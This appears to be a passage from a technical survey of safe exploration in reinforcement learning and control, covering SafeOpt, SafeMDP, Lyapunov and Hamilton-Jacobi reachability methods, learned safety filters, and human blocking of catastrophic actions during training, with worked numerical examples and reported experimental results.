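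SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two groups of certified settings. *Maximisers* are settings that could still be the best, because the upper end of their interval is at least as high as the highest lower end. *Expanders* are settings where a result at the upper end of the interval would certify at least one new setting. In the example, if the upper end at 0 is 1.0 above the threshold, a result that high could certify settings up to 0.5, so 0 is an expander. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval across both groups.

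A simpler rule would always try the certified setting whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. It can get stuck because settings just above the safety threshold look unrewarding, even when reaching a better region requires trying them. Sui and colleagues observed this in tests on 100 random functions, where SafeOpt found better settings on average.

Even an ideal algorithm has a limit. If it can learn $f$ only to within an accuracy $\epsilon$, it can certify no more than the settings it reaches by applying the rule repeatedly with $f(x) - \epsilon$ as the lower end. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial in the run is safe and SafeOpt eventually identifies a setting within $\epsilon$ of the best one inside this limit. The proof requires safe starting settings, a valid $L$, bounded noise and an upper limit $B$ on the squared RKHS norm of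 $f$. It also requires intervals that extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on either side of the mean, where

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can give about $f$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, the intervals after 100 trials extend more than 360 standard deviations. Practical versions therefore use a small constant instead, which led to the violations that Fiedler and colleagues measured.

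Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and on how the muscles of rats with spinal injuries responded to electrical stimulation. SafeOpt rarely chose anything below the threshold, while a standard algorithm without a safety rule soon did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied the method to a quadrotor drone, starting from controller settings known to be safe.

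SafeOpt's certified region never shrinks, because the algorithm keeps the highest lower confidence bound it has computed for each setting. The proof depends on this, but it also prevents later data from removing a setting that was wrongly certified as safe. The online check on the quadrotors, by contrast, could shrink the allowed region after a surprising measurement.

### Getting there and getting back

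Unlike an engineer, who can jump between settings, a rover has to drive from one place to another, and it may not be able to drive back. Researchers model such problems as *Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as keeping the ability to return. They showed that working with the full set of policies guaranteed safe in this sense is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their algorithm searches only some of the safe policies.

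Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduced the computation by separating the unknown safety of each state from the known effects of actions. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the region only if it meets three conditions:

1. SafeOpt's rule certifies that the state itself is safe.
2. The learner can reach the state in one step from the present region.
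3. From the state, the learner can return to the present region through certified states.

To check the third condition, the algorithm works backwards. It starts with the current region, adds every certified state from which one action leads into it, and repeats until it finds no more. A rover may be able to drive safely down into a crater whose walls are too steep to climb. The crater floor then fails the third condition, even if it is flat.

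The guarantee resembles SafeOpt's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the learner visits is safe, and after finitely many measurements the safe region contains everything that an algorithm with accuracy $\epsilon$ could safely reach. The guarantee requires SafeOpt's assumptions, and also that the learner knows exactly where each action leads and can travel between any two of its starting states without leaving the set of starting states.

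Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a cautious limit of 25. In 525 iterations, it explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater it could not have left. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck, and without the safety condition, it drove into the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. A version that ignored expanders was safe but explored only a small part of the area.

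The comparison shows that each part of the algorithm contributes, but it does not test the guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which in the paper's formula gives intervals of only 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration, and they report results for a single piece of terrain.

### Regions that lead back to rest

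SafeMDP assumes that the engineer knows how the machine moves but not which states are safe. For many machines, the engineer instead knows which states are failures, but not exactly how the machine moves. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) handles this case with a *Lyapunov function* $W(x)$, which is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If the controller makes $W$ fall everywhere in the region $W(x) \le c$ except at the resting point, the system cannot leave that region and eventually comes to rest. Control engineers call such a region a *region of attraction*. This requirement is stricter than avoiding failure, because the system must also come to rest.

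Under a fixed policy, the system moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)$, where $f$ is the known model and $g$ is its unknown error. The rate of change of $W$ is

$$\dot{W}(x) = \nabla W(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)\big),$$

so a Gaussian process interval for $g$ gives an interval for $\dot{W}$. Take $\dot{x} = -x + g(x)$ and $W(x) = x^2$. At $x = 1$, $\dot{W} = 2(-1 + g)$. If $g$ lies within ±0.8, $\dot{W}$ is at most −0.4 and the state passes. If the interval is ±1.1, $\dot{W}$ could be as high as 0.2, and the region must stop short of 1 until more data narrow the interval.

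A computer can check only a grid of states, so the upper end of the interval must be below $-L\tau$ at every grid state in the region. Here $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for $\dot{W}$ and $\tau$ is the grid spacing, so the margin allows for how much $\dot{W}$ can change between grid states. The algorithm finds the largest $c$ for which the region passes this check, takes a measurement where $g$ is most uncertain inside the region, and repeats.

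With probability at least $1-\delta$, every region computed in this way lies inside the true region of attraction. The theorem assumes a bound on the RKHS norm of $g$, bounded noise, and a Lyapunov function that is valid near the resting point from the start. The system must also be able to reach each chosen state without leaving the region, and applying the original policy at the boundary is sufficient for this.

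The test used a simulated upright pendulum that could not recover from a lean of more than 30 degrees. The prior model left out friction and underestimated the mass by a third, and the safe region computed from it alone included states from which the pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true safe region but was noticeably smaller. The experiment again used a fixed multiplier of 2.

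A fixed policy limits how far the region can grow, since a better policy could recover from more states. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) therefore updates the policy as well. The learner can try a different action if, according to the model, the next state will remain in the region. It uses the results to choose a policy that performs better and enlarges the region. The guarantee again holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes Lipschitz dynamics and policies, intervals that are correct for all states and actions at once, a given Lyapunov function and an initial policy that works in some small region. In simulation, the method improved a neural-network policy for a pendulum without letting the pendulum fall during training.

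### Excursions that end in a known safe set

Finding a Lyapunov function can be difficult. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, instead start with a small safe set and a fallback controller that keeps the system inside it. As in a predictive safety filter, the learner may leave this set only with a checked plan to return, and if the algorithm cannot find a new plan, the system completes the old one.

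The Gaussian process determines how far the predictions can be trusted. The algorithm encloses the possible states after each action in an ellipsoid, then computes a larger one that contains every state that could follow the next action. Suppose that, in one dimension, the possible error grows by 20 per cent at each step and the model adds up to 0.1 of new error. The total possible error is then 0.10 after one step, 0.22 after two, 0.36 after three and 0.54 after four. If the safe set extends 0.5 on either side of its centre, an excursion can last at most three steps. Once data have halved the error the model adds at each step to 0.05, the limit rises to six.

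Better predictions let the learner travel further from the known safe set, so the set itself does not have to grow. Koller and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints at all times. They assume that the initial safe set, its controller, and a bound on the RKHS norm of the model error are known. They tested the method on another simulated pendulum.

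### Safe equilibrium exploration

None of these results shows how far exploration can go when the dynamics are unknown and the learner can choose any policy. Yang and colleagues address this with safe equilibrium exploration (SEE). SEE uses their uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for every state-action pair. A *zone* is a set of these pairs, and it is safe if its states satisfy the constraints and every next state listed for its pairs is also a state in the zone. Within a safe zone, the learner therefore always has another safe action.

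Shorter lists make this condition easier to meet, so a better model allows a larger zone, and a larger zone provides data for a better model. SEE alternates between the two:

1. It finds the largest safe zone under the present lists. For each pair, it calculates how soon the system could fail if the worst listed state always followed and the learner always responded as well as possible. The pairs that never lead to failure form the zone.
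2. It tries every pair in the zone and replaces each list with the next state it observed.
3. It shortens the lists outside the zone by removing next states that would violate the Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a pair inside the zone leads to position 10, and a neighbouring pair one unit away could lead to position 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.73, the two next positions can differ by at most 1.73, which rules out 8 and 12. If 12 was the only dangerous position, the neighbouring pair can now join the zone.

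**Why growth requires continuity.** Suppose the zone is already the largest safe one under the present lists. Then any group of pairs that the learner might add contains at least one pair with a listed next state outside the enlarged zone. To add the group safely, the learner must first rule out that next state. It cannot try the pair, which lies outside the current zone, so it has to rely on data from inside. Those data can rule out behaviour outside the zone only under an assumption that connects the two, and SEE assumes Lipschitz continuity.

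The zone never shrinks, because SEE only removes entries from the lists. Every next state listed for a pair in the old zone was already inside that zone, so the old zone is still safe under the shorter lists. The next zone is the largest safe one under those lists, so it contains the old one. With finitely many states and actions, the process must stop at an *equilibrium*, where the data cannot shorten the lists further and the lists do not allow a larger zone. If the original lists contain the true next states and the Lipschitz constant is not too low, SEE never removes a true next state, and exploration stays safe.

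A listed next state is possible only if the learner can keep it and choose one next state for every other pair so that all the choices respect the Lipschitz constant together. Comparing next states two at a time therefore does not find every impossible one. Yang and colleagues represent each combination of a pair and a possible next state as a node in a graph, and connect two nodes from different pairs when they are compatible. A complete set of compatible choices is then a *clique*, a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. Finding one is the hard step, because deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard.

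SEE uses a simpler test that removes a node if some other pair has no node compatible with it. Such a node cannot belong to a complete set of choices, so the removal is always correct. But a node can pass the test even if the nodes it is compatible with in two other pairs conflict with each other. The test then keeps an impossible state, which can make the zone smaller than necessary but not unsafe. With $N$ pairs and at most $M$ next states per list, the worst-case running time grows as $N^3M^3$. In the first experiment, with 6,355 pairs and up to 13 entries per list, $N^3M^3$ is about $6 \times 10^{14}$.

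The three experiments were simulations on coarse grids, and none violated a constraint. For a *double integrator*, a point that accelerates along a line, SEE found the whole of the largest safe zone under the true dynamics in 8 rounds. For a vehicle avoiding an obstacle, it found 95.78 per cent in 10 rounds. For a pendulum, it found only 52 per cent in 14 rounds. In the double integrator, the result depended strongly on the Lipschitz constant, whose true value was 1.73:

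| Lipschitz constant used | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The sudden drop probably comes from the grid. Neighbouring pairs are one unit apart, so a constant of 2 no longer rules out next states that differ by two units. In the example above, positions 8 and 12 would stay on the list.

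The results also depended on what the learner knew at the start. In the double-integrator and pendulum tests, it was given the exact dynamics near the resting point. When Yang and colleagues withheld this information for the double integrator, SEE found 0.04 per cent of the zone. Away from the resting point, much longer initial lists only slowed exploration for the double integrator, but moderately longer lists for the pendulum cut the share of the zone found from 52 to 10 per cent.

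The experiments were also favourable because each initial list was centred on the true next state, which guaranteed that the main safety assumption held. The method also assumes that the experimenter can start the system in any state, which makes it easy to try every pair in the zone. A real machine would have to travel to each state first.

### Exploration when actions have random results

SEE and SafeMDP assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, but a rover on sand may slide sideways. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that knows the probability of each possible next state but does not know which states are safe, whereas the learner in SEE knows which states are failures but not where its actions lead.

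Because actions can have random outcomes, Safe Stochastic Explorer changes SafeMDP's conditions for reaching a state and returning. The learner may aim for a new state only if every state it could land in is certified and allows a return. Since a slip could carry the learner off a fixed path, the algorithm keeps only states from which the learner can choose new actions after each slip and eventually return with probability 1, without risking an uncertified state. The algorithm rejects an action that usually moves the rover along a ledge but occasionally sends it over the edge.

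In the main test, a simulated robot had only a 35 per cent chance of moving to the intended square, and otherwise landed on one of two neighbouring squares. Shinde and colleagues compared their method with an earlier algorithm that ignores random motion. They modified that algorithm to check its next intended state. The table includes a version for continuous positions and a simulated arm that had to push past containers without tipping them too far.

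| Test | Runs per method | Violations, earlier algorithm | Violations, Safe Stochastic Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | 80 | 65% | 0% |
| Robot with continuous positions | 425 | 49.8% | 6.82% |
| Arm pushing containers | 55 | 50.9% | 0% or 3.64%, depending on the assumed randomness |

With zero violations in 80 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The continuous version drops the return condition because it is hard to compute, so the robot can get stuck. Shinde and colleagues attribute its violations mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process parameters. The algorithm's assumed noise nearly matched the simulated noise, so the test is weak evidence of how it performs when the probabilities are wrong. A real arm also pushed past weighted crisp tubes without a violation, but two arrangements are too few to estimate a failure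 rate.

The continuous version can also relax its safety margin when it runs out of places to explore. Doing so raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 70 to 88 per cent, but it also raised the violation rate from 6.82 to 9.88 per cent.

### Why exploration can stop short of the true safe set

Suppose the performance in the SafeOpt example is 0.7 above the threshold at $x = 0$ and falls by 1 per unit, so settings up to 0.7 are safe. Available settings are 0.1 apart, and the algorithm can learn each value to within 0.1. With $L = 2$, it certifies settings up to 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.5. At 0.5, the lower end of the confidence interval is only 0.1 above the threshold. This certifies settings only up to 0.55, and the next one is 0.6, so exploration stops. With $L = 4$ it stops at 0.3, and with $L = 8$ it never leaves the starting point. With the correct constant, $L = 1$, it stops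 at 0.6 rather than 0.7 because of the remaining uncertainty.

Unsafe gaps between safe regions also stop exploration. The Lipschitz rule certifies a setting only if every setting closer to the known one is also safe, so it cannot certify a safe region beyond an unsafe one. Yang and colleagues note that a learner would usually have to restart inside such a region to explore it. For the pendulum, they cannot tell how much of the missing 48 per cent was impossible to certify from the available knowledge and how much the approximate test missed.

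The return condition excludes other safe states. A rover on a flat crater floor might drive around forever without failing, so reachability analysis would include the floor in the safe set. SafeMDP still keeps the rover out, because the rover could not come back to explore elsewhere. Lyapunov methods, by contrast, accept a state only if they can also accept every state with the same or a lower value of $W$, so one doubtful state can exclude many safe ones with the same or higher values.

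Sui and colleagues mention that an algorithm can rely on the Gaussian process intervals alone, without a separate Lipschitz constant. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* presents an algorithm of this kind, which chooses the safe trial that is expected to give the most information and doesn't need to divide the inputs into a grid. Without the constant, safety depends entirely on the kernel and the width of the intervals.

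Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a Lipschitz constant that is too high and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, but never below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop, because a constant below the true value also makes the region grow. Progress therefore does not show that the constant is still safe.

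## Reachability for systems with many dimensions

A grid for six state variables can need a trillion points, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) report in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that engineers have not applied grid methods in practice to larger systems. A simplified drone model with ten variables, at 50 points each, needs about $10^{17}$ points. Herbert and colleagues estimate a millisecond per point, so the calculation would take about three million years. Most methods that avoid this limit give up either part of the safe set or part of the guarantee.

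### Splitting the system into parts

If a drone stays nearly level, its forward, sideways and vertical motions barely affect one another. Herbert and colleagues therefore split their ten-variable model into three independent parts. Forward motion has four variables (position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt), sideways motion has the same four, and vertical motion has two. Each of the larger grids has about 5.8 million points. The drone is safe if every part is safe, so

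$$V(x) = \min\{V_1(x_1),\; V_2(x_2),\; V_3(x_3)\}.$$

The formula gives the exact safe set for this model because each part has its own action and disturbance, and the constraints limit each variable separately. A pillar in the middle of the room would make this split invalid, since the safe forward positions would then depend on the sideways position.

Analyzing parts of a system separately is riskier when they share an action. Suppose one part is safe only if the vehicle turns left now, and another only if it turns right. Each part has a safe action, so both values are positive, but the vehicle cannot turn both ways, so the formula overstates its safety. If the parts only slightly influence each other's motion, the designer can add that influence to each part's disturbance bound, which preserves the guarantee but shrinks the safe set.

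### Starting from an old solution

Even after the split, recomputing the drone's safe set for a new disturbance bound took 3.1 hours on a 2015 laptop. Starting from the previous safety values cut this to 22 minutes, and first solving on a coarse grid cut it to 2 minutes.

A warm start, which begins the calculation from old values, can settle on the wrong answer because the equation for the settled value has many solutions. For example, any constant below the lowest margin is a solution, since it stays the same along every path. The true safety value is the largest solution. The usual calculation starts from the margin $l$, which is at least as high as every solution, and each pass preserves this order, so the values come down and settle at the largest solution. A warm start can settle at or below the true value, but not above it. It may therefore lose part of the safe set, but it does not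 weaken the guarantee if the calculation runs until the values stop changing. If the calculation stops early, some values may still be too high.

### Enclosing the possible states in boxes

A predictive filter needs only an outer limit on where the system could go in the next few steps, not the whole safe set. A box can serve as this limit and takes little computation, because the computer tracks only two of its corners, the one with the lowest value of every variable and the one with the highest. At each moment, it moves each corner using the values in the box that push that corner furthest outwards.

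Suppose the descending vehicle is at 2 metres, falls at 3 m/s and applies full thrust for half a second, with a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The true state must then lie in a box whose lower corner is an altitude of 1.06 metres with a fall of 0.75 m/s, and whose upper corner is 1.44 metres with a climb of 0.75 m/s. The box also contains impossible states, such as an altitude of 1.06 metres with a climb of 0.75 m/s, because the disturbance that produces the fastest climb also produces the highest altitude. These extra states make the filter more cautious than necessary, and they accumulate over longer predictions.

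*Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability*, by Cao and Coogan, combines such boxes with Gaussian process bounds on the unknown part of the dynamics. As in Koller and colleagues' method, the system may leave a known safe set only with a plan that brings it back. When the data allow it, the plan can lead to the goal instead. For $n$ state variables, the method tracks $2n$ numbers over time instead of filling a grid.

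The guarantee holds with high probability if the Gaussian process bounds cover the disturbance at all states at once, although the simulations used intervals of three standard deviations. The user must also supply the initial safe set and a controller that keeps the system safe from there. In simulations, a car with four state variables crossed an icy road and a drone with six flew through wind. Choosing each action took about 18 minutes for the car and 9 minutes for the drone, while the actions lasted 0.05 and 0.2 seconds. Choosing was slow because the search for a good plan has to predict a great many boxes, even though each prediction is fast.

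### Approximating the safety value with a neural network

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates the safety value from a state and a time. At randomly sampled states and times, the training procedure calculates the slopes of the network's output and inserts them into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. It then adjusts the network to reduce the *residual*, the amount by which the equation fails to hold. As Lin and Bansal (2023) explain in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, the computational resources required depend on the complexity of the value function rather than the resolution of a grid.

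The residual never reaches zero everywhere, and its sign determines whether the error is dangerous. Let $W(x,t)$ be the estimate, and suppose that at every state and time

$$W \le l \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d} \nabla W \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge 0.$$

The condition on the slopes means that the controller can keep $W$ from falling, even under the worst disturbance. Since the present margin is always at least $W$, it never drops below the starting value of $W$. The estimate therefore cannot exceed the true safety value unless one of the two conditions fails somewhere.

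Ordinary training penalises positive and negative residuals equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a collision-avoidance problem with two aircraft and six state variables, DeepReach overstated the safety value at about half of all states and classified 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) identifies a further bias towards optimism at kinks, in networks that satisfy the equation everywhere else.

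ConDR trains the network to favour cautious errors. The form of the network guarantees $W \le l$, and training pushes the left side of the slope condition above a small positive margin $\epsilon$, so that small errors do not make it negative. An exact solution to the modified problem would understate the true value by at most $\epsilon$ times the remaining time. In the same aircraft problem, ConDR overstated the value at 0.6 per cent of states and classified 0.06 per cent of unsafe states as safe. It also classified 0.65 per cent of safe states as unsafe, compared with 0.32 per cent for DeepReach.

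Givens and colleagues then used the learned values in least-restrictive filters. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision.

| System | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three cars | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
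| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because nobody had checked that the starting states were safe. In another test of the six-variable problem, every run started from a state that an exact solution showed to be safe. Against an opponent trained to cause collisions, 7.8 per cent of runs with the ConDR filter still ended in a collision, though a correct safety value should have prevented nearly all of these.

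### Checking a learned safe set by sampling

A neural safety value is an estimate, so the proof that the system can never cross a level surface no longer applies without a further check. Lin and Bansal's check treats the network as a black box. It draws $N$ random states from the claimed safe set $S$, simulates the learned controller from each one and counts the failures, $k$. For any $\epsilon$ that satisfies

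$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j} \le \beta,$$

the unsafe fraction of $S$ is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence of at least $1-\beta$. The left side is the probability of finding $k$ or fewer failures if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set were unsafe. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most one state in 1,000 is unsafe, the check needs 6,905 samples without a failure, or about 9,200 with one. Lin and Bansal prove that *conformal prediction*, a common way to attach error rates to machine-learning predictions, leads to the same formula.

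They applied the check to a three-car problem with nine state variables. In one claimed safe set, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, which implies with 90 per cent confidence that at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe. An earlier version of the check accepted only sets with no sampled failures, so it could verify only 56 per cent of the state space. Tolerating some failures raised this to 81 per cent, but lowered the guaranteed safe fraction from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent. For a rocket landing while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the original DeepReach solution reached the 99.99 per cent safety level. After retraining on simulated results, 19 per cent of the state space did.

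The probability $\epsilon$ applies to a state drawn at random from the set, and $\beta$ covers the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Neither is the probability that a training run will be safe. A learner that keeps exploring outwards repeatedly triggers the fallback at the edge of the set, where a small error in the safety value can misclassify a state. If 0.021 per cent of the set is unsafe and all the unsafe states lie in an outer layer that makes up 1 per cent of the set, then 2.1 per cent of that layer is unsafe. The simulations also cover only a fixed period and a model without disturbances. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

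Givens and colleagues sample the residual instead. They use 200,000 random points to calculate an upper limit on the violation that holds over 99 per cent of the domain, with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the limit held everywhere, lowering the estimated value by a corresponding amount would give a guaranteed safe set. But the system can pass through the remaining 1 per cent, so they do not present the result as a formal certificate.

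Other methods try to prove that the conditions hold throughout a region. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for states that violate these conditions, retrains the network on those states, and periodically attempts a proof with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. A successful proof covers every state in the region, but it applies to a neural model of the dynamics learned from data, so the difference between that model and the real machine needs a separate bound.

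### Learning the safety value by reinforcement learning

DeepReach needs equations of motion. Reinforcement learning can estimate a safety value from observed transitions alone, but ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while a safety value records the lowest margin. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, connected the two with a discounted safety equation:

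$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \max_{u}\min_{d} V(x^+) \Big\},$$

where $x^+$ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. One way to read the equation is that the run ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case only the present margin counts. With $\gamma = 1$, it becomes the exact equation for a system that moves in steps.

Discounting removes the false solutions that complicate warm starts. Suppose two estimates of $V$ differ by at most 1 at any state. Taking maximums and minimums cannot enlarge the difference, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks it, so after one update the estimates differ by at most $\gamma$. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same answer from any starting guess. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues had proved this property for an earlier discounted formulation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi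 Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

However, the unique answer is too optimistic. The discounted value is never below the exact one, because the equation mixes in the present margin, which is at least as high as the worst margin to come. Suppose the present margin is 1 metre, but at the next step the system will unavoidably be 0.1 metres inside the failure region and stay there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-0.1) = 0.01$, so the state is classified as safe even though failure is certain. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is −0.089, which is correctly negative. But if the margin stays at 1 metre for ten steps before the same failure, even $\gamma = 0.99$ gives 0.005. The overestimate disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but learning slows down. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it can take about 690 updates to halve an error in the learned value.

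Neural networks add their own errors. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) warns that a safe set learned by a neural network may include unsafe states, and proposes formally verifying the learned filter. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a related discounted equation, reinforcement-learning updates converge to the correct solution as the time steps shrink. The proof supports using the equation, but does not bound the error of a particular trained network.

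These methods handle far more variables than a grid can. Ganai and colleagues list results with up to 112 variables, the largest from a system that senses its surroundings by lidar. However, most of the model-free methods in their list ignore disturbances. A model-free learner also has to fail in order to learn where failure begins, so it usually needs a simulator or a machine that is acceptable to damage.

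### Learning a filter inside a learned model

A learner that has a model of the machine can experience failures in the model instead of on the machine. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learned such a model with five neural networks. They used the networks' average prediction as the model and set the disturbance bound at three standard deviations of the disagreement between the networks. The bound depended on the action as well as the state, because a model may predict a gentle turn better than a sharp one. They then computed the safe set on a grid.

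For a simulated pendulum with 300 training samples, the computed set lay inside the true safe set, while a set based only on the average prediction extended beyond it. A small wheeled robot carrying a load stayed inside its permitted area with the new filter, but left it when the filter used a standard textbook model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale well to more variables, and that disagreement between networks may not reflect the true error, since all five networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

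Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar measure of uncertainty but replace the grid with reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

1. It trains a group of neural networks to predict the machine's motion, starting from an initial set of recorded data.
2. Inside this model, it trains a filter to avoid both failures and regions where the networks disagree too much.
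3. It trains the task policy with the filter switched on, using both the model and the real environment.
4. It adds the new data and starts again. The model becomes reliable in more places, so the next filter can allow more.

At each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary and replaces any action on the rejected side with the nearest allowed action. Training rewards the filter for every step without a failure or excessive uncertainty, and penalises it for rejecting more actions than necessary.

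Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart with four state variables had to balance a pole and reach a goal. The other used a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. In both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods they compared it with, and on the cart task it failed at most once per run. It earned more reward than the other two safe methods on the cart task and matched the better of them on the walker. A version of model-based learning without safety measures earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

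These failure rates are measured, and no theorem limits failures in the real environment. The filter's reliability depends on how accurate the model is in the regions where the networks agree. The counts also exclude the initial data collection, which has to be made safe by other means. On the walker, performance stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues list the slow expansion of the reliable region in high dimensions as a limitation.

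### Combining reward and safety in one equation

A filter and a task policy that learn separately can end up in conflict, with the policy repeatedly pushing against the edge of the safe set. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy on a value that combines both aims:

$$Q(x,u,d) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\, l(x)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ r + E\big[\max_{u'}\min_{d'} Q(x^+,u',d')\big],\; Q^{\text{safe}}(x,u,d) \Big\}.$$

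Here $r$ is the reward for the step, and $Q^{\text{safe}}$ is the discounted safety value of the current policy after taking action $u$ under disturbance $d$. The outer minimum caps the future reward at the safety value, so a large reward cannot make up for an action that leads to failure. The algorithm learns $Q^{\text{safe}}$ faster than $Q$ so the safety estimate can keep up with the changing policy.

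The cap must not cut off reward in safe states, so Rao and colleagues multiply the safety margin by a large constant $K$. Their proof requires

$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,m},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $m$ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy allows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $m = 0.1$, $K$ must be at least 1,010. For finite tables of states and actions, they prove that learning then converges to the best policy among those that are always safe, under conditions that include ending up close enough to a safe solution. The theorem does not make the trials safe while the learner is still finding that solution.

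For larger problems, Rao and colleagues use neural networks, which the proof does not cover. They tested these on 11 simulated robot tasks with an opponent that tried to cause failures, using 1,500 evaluation runs per task. The average safety cost per run was at most 0.03. A separate least-restrictive filter reached 0.35 on its worst task, and a common method that penalises expected cost reached 153. The combined policy also earned more reward than the filtered one on ten of the 11 tasks. These figures were all measured after training, so they do not include failures during training. Rao and colleagues add that very large values of $K$ can make training unstable, and that the method needs a well-defined safety margin and full knowledge of the state.

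### Safety values from camera images

A robot that relies on a camera does not know its full state. A single image may show how high a drone is, but not how fast it is falling, and the safety value depends on both. Ganai and colleagues list a 2021 racing method that compressed each camera image and the car's speed into 40 numbers, and a 2022 method that gave its networks four colour images at a time. Both methods learn an estimate of the safety value, and its reliability has to be measured because there is no exact solution to compare it with.

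*GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses systems whose perception networks are under attack, for example through subtly altered images. It combines Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with neural network verification, which calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output over a given range of inputs. If the network estimates the robot's position, these limits show how far an altered image could shift the estimate, and a filter can require every position within them to be safe. The limits are guaranteed for the assumed range of alterations, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images still has to be tested on real scenes.

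## Having a person intervene during training

Reachability methods need a designer to define failure in measurable terms, such as an altitude of zero. A person can often recognise a dangerous action without such a definition, as a driving instructor does. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues turned this kind of supervision into a procedure for training a learner without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as any action that the overseer considers unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, this would include hitting a pedestrian but not driving too slowly.

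### From human blocking to a trained classifier

The person controls the connection between the learner and its environment. Each step goes as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action $a$ in state $s$, and the person looks at both.
2. If the action is acceptable, the person lets it through.
3. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action $a^*$ instead, and the learner receives a penalty in place of its reward.
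4. The computer records the state, the proposed action and the person's decision.

These records are used to train a classifier to imitate the person's decisions. Once the classifier performs well on decisions it wasn't trained on, it permanently replaces the person in overseeing the learner. Like the least-restrictive rule, the procedure works with any learning algorithm.

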